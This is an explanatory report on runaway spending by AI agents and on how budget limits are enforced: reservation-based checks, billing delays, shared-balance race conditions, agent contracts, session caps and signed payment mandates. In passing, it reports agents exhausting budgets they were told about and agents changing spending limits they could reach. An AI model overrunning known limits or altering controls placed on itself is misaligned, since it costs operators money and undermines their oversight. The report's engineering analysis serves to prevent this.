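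None of the bills described above arose this way, but people who run many agents on purpose have shown how the costs add up. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 agents on a large open-source project for 30 days. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of such an operation at $300,000 to $1.3 million a month, depending on how fast the agents run. That is $100 to $433 per agent per day, an amount that would attract little attention if only one agent were running.

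Heavy users now commonly run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's own daily users regularly had Codex do more than 60 hours of work in a day. That requires an average of more than two and a half agents running at once for all 24 hours.

The table sets out the causes of the four bills and what the agent had been told.

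| Case | Reported cost | Cause | Budget given to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $6,531 in about a day, later cut to $1,894 | Oversized plan, deployed repeatedly | None mentioned, only a deadline |
| Amazon's matching project | $1.8 million, unnoticed for five months | Repeated calls, according to one weak source | The project had one, but there is no sign that the model received it |
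| Jenkins's weekend | $1,000 | Automatic refills and unfocused work | None mentioned, and no company limit on Jenkins |
| artlu's text file | About $200 in a week | Retry loop with a paid backup | None mentioned |

A limit was missing in all four cases, and none shows an agent breaking a limit it knew about. Evidence that agents break known limits comes from experiments such as those of Sonthalia and colleagues, in which agents often used up a token budget they had been told about.

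News coverage sometimes groups overspending by agents with other large bills. Alongside the DN42 case, InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had stolen the agency's keys and used them to run Claude. Both cases involved credentials with too few restrictions, but the agency's bill resulted from theft, and no change in an agent's behaviour would have prevented it.

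### How unusual such bills are

Nobody publishes a count of the agent runs that ended without incident, so these four cases can't show how common large bills are. They are also a biased sample, because people report a $6,531 bill for a hopeless scan but not a $9 bill for a $5 job, even if small overruns like that cost more in total.

Many of the people who tell these stories also have something to gain. The DN42 operator appealed for donations, and Amazon sells tools for controlling AI costs, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*. Surveys don't rely on single stories, but the companies behind them may also have something to gain. Lichtenberg cites one by WitnessAI, which sells AI security software. In it, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said that this happened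 mostly or always. The survey counts companies rather than runs, and an AI project can go over budget because of salaries or delays as well as tokens.

A large bill may also be intentional. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. The heaviest users spend more in an ordinary day than the DN42 agent did in 24 hours, and Jenkins's whole weekend cost less than two days of an average researcher's token use. Smékal's software tasks, by contrast, typically cost between 11 cents and $1.16 each. The size of a bill is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent overspent unless one also knows what the work was worth and what the operator expected to pay.

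High normal spending also makes a faulty run harder to spot. Lichtenberg repeats a report that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving employees uncapped access. If its spending was even, the failed matching project cost $360,000 a month, less than a thousandth of that sum. Someone looking only at the company's total would almost certainly have missed it, although anyone comparing the project's spending with its own budget could have seen the overrun within weeks.

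## How spending limits are enforced on software agents

To prevent an overrun, something outside the agent has to check each paid action before it happens, much as a broker can check an order before sending it to an exchange. Comparing a project's spending with its budget reveals an overrun only after the money has been spent.

### Reserving money before each action

A reliable check works like the hold that a petrol station places on a bank card before the driver fills the tank. It has five steps:

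1. Estimate the most that the next action could cost.
2. Refuse the action if the balance is lower than that.
3. Otherwise, reserve the amount so that nothing else can spend it.
4. Carry out the action.
5. Settle by charging the actual cost and returning the rest to the balance.

Suppose an agent has $1.00 left, and its model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The next call has 50,000 tokens of input and an output limit of 8,000. It can cost at most 10 + 8 = 18 cents, so the software reserves that amount. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs 11 cents, the software releases the other 7, and the agent has 89 cents left.

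*Budgets, Rate Limits* describes how LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from many users or agents to model providers, reserves the cost of each request by default. If a request sets no output limit, LiteLLM bases the reservation on the model's configured limit, which may be far more than the answer needs. It can't reserve the full cost of a batch job, because the request contains only a reference to a file of prompts.

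The method also depends on reliable records of spending. Without a database, LiteLLM has no running total to compare with its overall budget, so it logs one warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit. Deployments with a database can use a stricter setting that rejects requests when LiteLLM can't confirm current spending.

Cautious estimates leave money unused. The budget library in *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average by default, and 2.5 times in the typical case. In one live test with a 5-cent cap, it allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest, although it had spent only 4.04 cents. At that average cost, about 27 tasks would have fit under the cap. Counting tokens exactly beforehand nearly eliminated the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

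An estimate can also be too low. Khan warns that providers of some reasoning models bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, he recommends using the provider's own reasoning controls as the main limit.

### Limits that read the bill afterwards

Alerts and monthly caps often rely on billing records, which arrive late. The extra spending they let through is

overshoot = spending rate × delay.

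The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour. With a cap enforced using billing data eight hours old, it would have spent about another $2,180 (8 × $272) after reaching the limit. A lower cap doesn't shorten the delay, so even a $100 cap would have ended in a bill of nearly $2,280.

AWS says that its budgeting tool, AWS Budgets, typically updates every 8 to 12 hours, and that costs may pass a threshold before the customer is notified. The tool can respond automatically, for example by blocking new servers, but only once the same data arrives. InfoQ puts the lag in AWS's cost data at up to 24 hours, long enough for the DN42 agent to run up its entire bill. Server launches appear in AWS's activity log within minutes, so an alert on launches would work much sooner. A rule that forbids the agent to launch large servers doesn't need billing data.

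Other providers have shorter delays. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for the company's caps on model use. An agent spending $272 an hour would spend about $45 in that time, and the customer pays for any spending over the cap.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a wider set of caps, which cover the Gemini API and three other services. Each cap applies to one service in one project for a calendar month. Google emails the owners at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then pauses new requests but lets those in progress finish. Servers and storage that are already running stay on and keep adding charges, so such a cap wouldn't have stopped a fleet like the DN42 agent's.

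A "budget" on a settings page may not limit spending. A forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of OpenAI's monthly project budget as a soft threshold, after which requests continued as normal. OpenAI's *Spend limits* now distinguishes alerts from hard limits, which block further requests, although spending can still slightly exceed them.

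### Many agents, one balance

Even when the balance is up to date, agents can overspend if several of them read it at once. Suppose twenty sub-agents share $100, and each is about to start a job that costs $20. All twenty check the balance, find $100 and start, committing $400 in total. If each has to reserve $20 before starting, the first five reservations use up the $100 and the software refuses the other fifteen.

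If the jobs turn out to cost only $5 each, the refunds allow more of them to start later. In the end 17 jobs run, and the last $15 stays unspent because it is less than one reservation.

The software must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can both pass the check before either has reserved anything. Khan reproduced this fault with three agents that shared a tiny budget. In the table, one unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the methods that checked an estimated cost used an estimate of 31.

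| Method | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, checked but not reserved | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared balance, checked and reserved in one step | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first method overspent in all 30 trials, and the other methods never did. Because the trials were nearly identical, they show how the fault works but not how often it happens. They also show that when estimates are high, preventing overspending can block calls that would have fitted within the limit. Two calls would have fitted within 60 units, but the shared balance allowed only one. The equal split allowed none, because it gave each agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call.

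Khan's library is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that uses the same budget twice, so a programmer can't accidentally let an agent spend the same budget twice by forgetting a lock. For a single agent, a four-line counter with the same estimates worked just as well.

Khan also collected 110 reports and feature requests about agent budgets from public software projects, and classed 11 of them as problems with delegation to sub-agents. Khan searched specifically for budget problems, so the collection can't show how common they are.

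Microsoft found a similar fault while building TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes, each with its own counter starting at zero, so a $2 limit for the run allowed $4 of spending. The system still passed every test. Microsoft fixed the fault by giving both agents one shared ledger.

### Agent Contracts

A parent agent that delegates work also has to decide how much each sub-agent may spend. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, proposed that every agent should work under a contract with seven parts:

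- the input it receives
- the output it must produce
- the skills and tools it may use
- its limits on resources such as tokens, searches and money
- its time limit
- the criteria for success
- the conditions that end the contract.

A contract ends as fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out first), expired or cancelled from outside.

Under their main rule, the budgets that a parent gives its sub-agents must add up to no more than its own:

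b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

If sub-agents' budgets come out of their parent's, an agent with $10, its ten sub-agents and their hundred sub-agents can spend only $10 in total, instead of the $1,110 they could spend if each had its own $10. Ye and Tan also suggest that the parent keep back 10 to 15% for coordination and surprises. For example, a parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three workers 30,000 each. If the first worker finishes after using 18,000, its other 12,000 go back to the parent, which then has 22,000 for a worker that needs more.

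Four experiments tested the framework with Gemini 2.5 models. In the largest, one agent wrote programs for 70 problems, and another tested them and asked for revisions. Agents under contract had at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and they received updates on their usage. Agents without contracts had six rounds, no token limit and no updates.

The contracts cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The token cap can't have produced the saving, because the published variance shows that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the updates or other differences in the instructions, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The 90% figure also doesn't describe a typical problem, because use without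 contracts varied so widely that a few very long runs probably raised the average.

In the second experiment, a team of three agents researched 50 topics, and the workers' budgets never added up to more than the parent's. The software enforces that limit when it assigns the budgets, so the result confirms that the check works, but it doesn't show that spending always stayed within the budgets. One agent used 56,000 tokens against an allowance of 40,000 before the software halted it. Ye and Tan explain that a monitor can count a call's tokens only after the call ends. A 15% reserve on the team's 100,000 tokens would not have covered that 16,000-token overrun.

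The other two experiments were smaller. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, quality thresholds and a limit on rounds cut token use by 23% without a measurable loss of quality. Agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit.

### Caps on a session or a run

Several companies now sell or publish tools that cap spending per task instead of per month. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap on a session of its hosted agents. The platform adds up the cost of tokens, web searches and running time at list prices, and checks the total before each model request. It doesn't reserve the cost of the next request, so a session with a 50-cent cap may stop at 53 cents.

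All sub-agents in a session share the cap, but each may have a request in progress when total spending reaches it. With twenty sub-agents and requests that cost 10 cents each, the session could exceed the cap by almost $2. The cap also applies to each session separately, so an operator who schedules thirty sessions with a $20 cap can spend $600.

LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on the number of model calls and the dollars spent in a session. LiteLLM adds each call's cost after the call, so a session can exceed its dollar limit, and the sample error message shows $5.0032 spent against a limit of $5.00. The counters expire after an hour by default, so operators need to change that setting for longer sessions. A limit on calls cannot replace a limit on dollars, because one call can cost many times as much as another. When Khan gave agents a cap of about half a cent and relied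 on step limits to enforce it, spending reached up to 14 times the cap.

TokenOps attaches the same label to every call in a run, even when the run spans several services, and checks the run's total before each call. By default, it reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared ledger after the call. This is fast, but the copy can be slightly out of date. The strict version reads the shared ledger instead, which adds a network round trip to each call.

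The rules in TokenOps are written in ordinary code because Microsoft didn't want the model being controlled to decide whether to stop. Agents have sometimes changed limits they had access to, so the spending counter and the power to raise the limit should both be out of the agent's reach.

### Signed limits on purchases

A spending cap doesn't ensure that an agent buys what the customer wanted. A payment mandate is a digitally signed statement of what the customer has approved, such as one pair of running shoes, for no more than $120, to be bought by Friday. The agent presents the mandate at checkout, and the seller or payment company verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the terms. If the agent changes $120 to $200, the signature no longer matches. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates of this kind.

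A customer's signature on a mandate proves what they agreed to, but it doesn't show how often an agent has used the mandate. Two sub-agents could present the same mandate to two shops at the same moment. To prevent a double purchase, the payment company has to reserve the amount or mark the mandate as used before it approves either payment. Amazon's payment service for agents takes a simpler approach and gives each session a maximum amount and an expiry time.

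### Stopping without losing the work

A hard stop can waste everything the agent has already spent. In *Budgets*, a guide for Anthropic's developers, Avilla (2026) gave an agent 10 cents to research and write a market report. The agent launched ten web searches from one script, and the session stopped at 12 cents with nothing written. But the platform had paused the session and kept its files and history, so the agent continued when Avilla raised the cap to $5, and it finished at $1.83.

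In the log, the agent writes its report only in the last few actions. If a cap of $1.70 had permanently ended the session, the operator would probably have paid for nearly all the research and received no report. Some of Sonthalia and colleagues' runs ended this way.

Half-finished changes can be worse than none. An agent that renames a function in six of ten files leaves a program that doesn't run. To avoid this, the agent can work on a separate copy, save each version that works, and replace the original only when the change is complete.

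Actions outside the computer are harder to undo. If a run stops just after the agent sends a payment, the software may have no record of whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each such action and reserves the resources it needs before sending it. After a crash, the system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically repeat the action, since that could pay the same bill twice. It would be safer to keep the full amount reserved until someone has confirmed what happened.

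A warning before the limit gives the agent a chance to finish properly. When the agent has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer from what it has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps limits the length of the answer or halts the run.

A warning at a fixed percentage of the budget doesn't suit every budget. Suppose one action can cost up to 40 cents and finishing takes 60 cents. The warning has to come while at least $1.00 remains, in case the agent is about to take an expensive action. A warning at 80% of a $5 budget leaves that much, but at 80% of a $2 budget it leaves only 40 cents, too little to finish even if the agent stops exploring at once. Like a drone's battery reserve, the threshold should depend on what the remaining steps need. Avilla's agent would probably have gone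 past any warning, since ten searches at a cent each were enough to use up its whole budget.

The harness can also reserve part of the budget for finishing, so the agent can't spend it on anything else. Li and colleagues' search program did this by keeping a few tokens for a final answer.

Softer limits let the agent continue more slowly or more cheaply. AWS suggests reducing the request rate as a daily budget runs low, which gives people more time to step in. LiteLLM lets users who have exhausted their budgets keep using models that the operator has priced at zero, such as those on the operator's own machines.

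An agent that needs more money can also ask for it. When a session reaches its cap, Anthropic's platform can notify a supervising program or person, who decides whether to raise the cap. Automatic top-ups add money without that decision. LiteLLM can grant a team member an increase that expires on a set date. Lifting a Google Cloud cap is riskier, because a cap lifted by hand stays off for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises its amount. A customer who lifts a cap to finish one job may therefore have no cap for weeks.

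Few measurements show how well these remedies work. Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The trials compared the warnings and other rules together against no controls. Microsoft also notes that the system can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so some of the cheaper runs may have produced worse answers. Measuring what a warning or a finishing reserve adds would require giving the same agent the same cap with and without that feature and counting the usable results.
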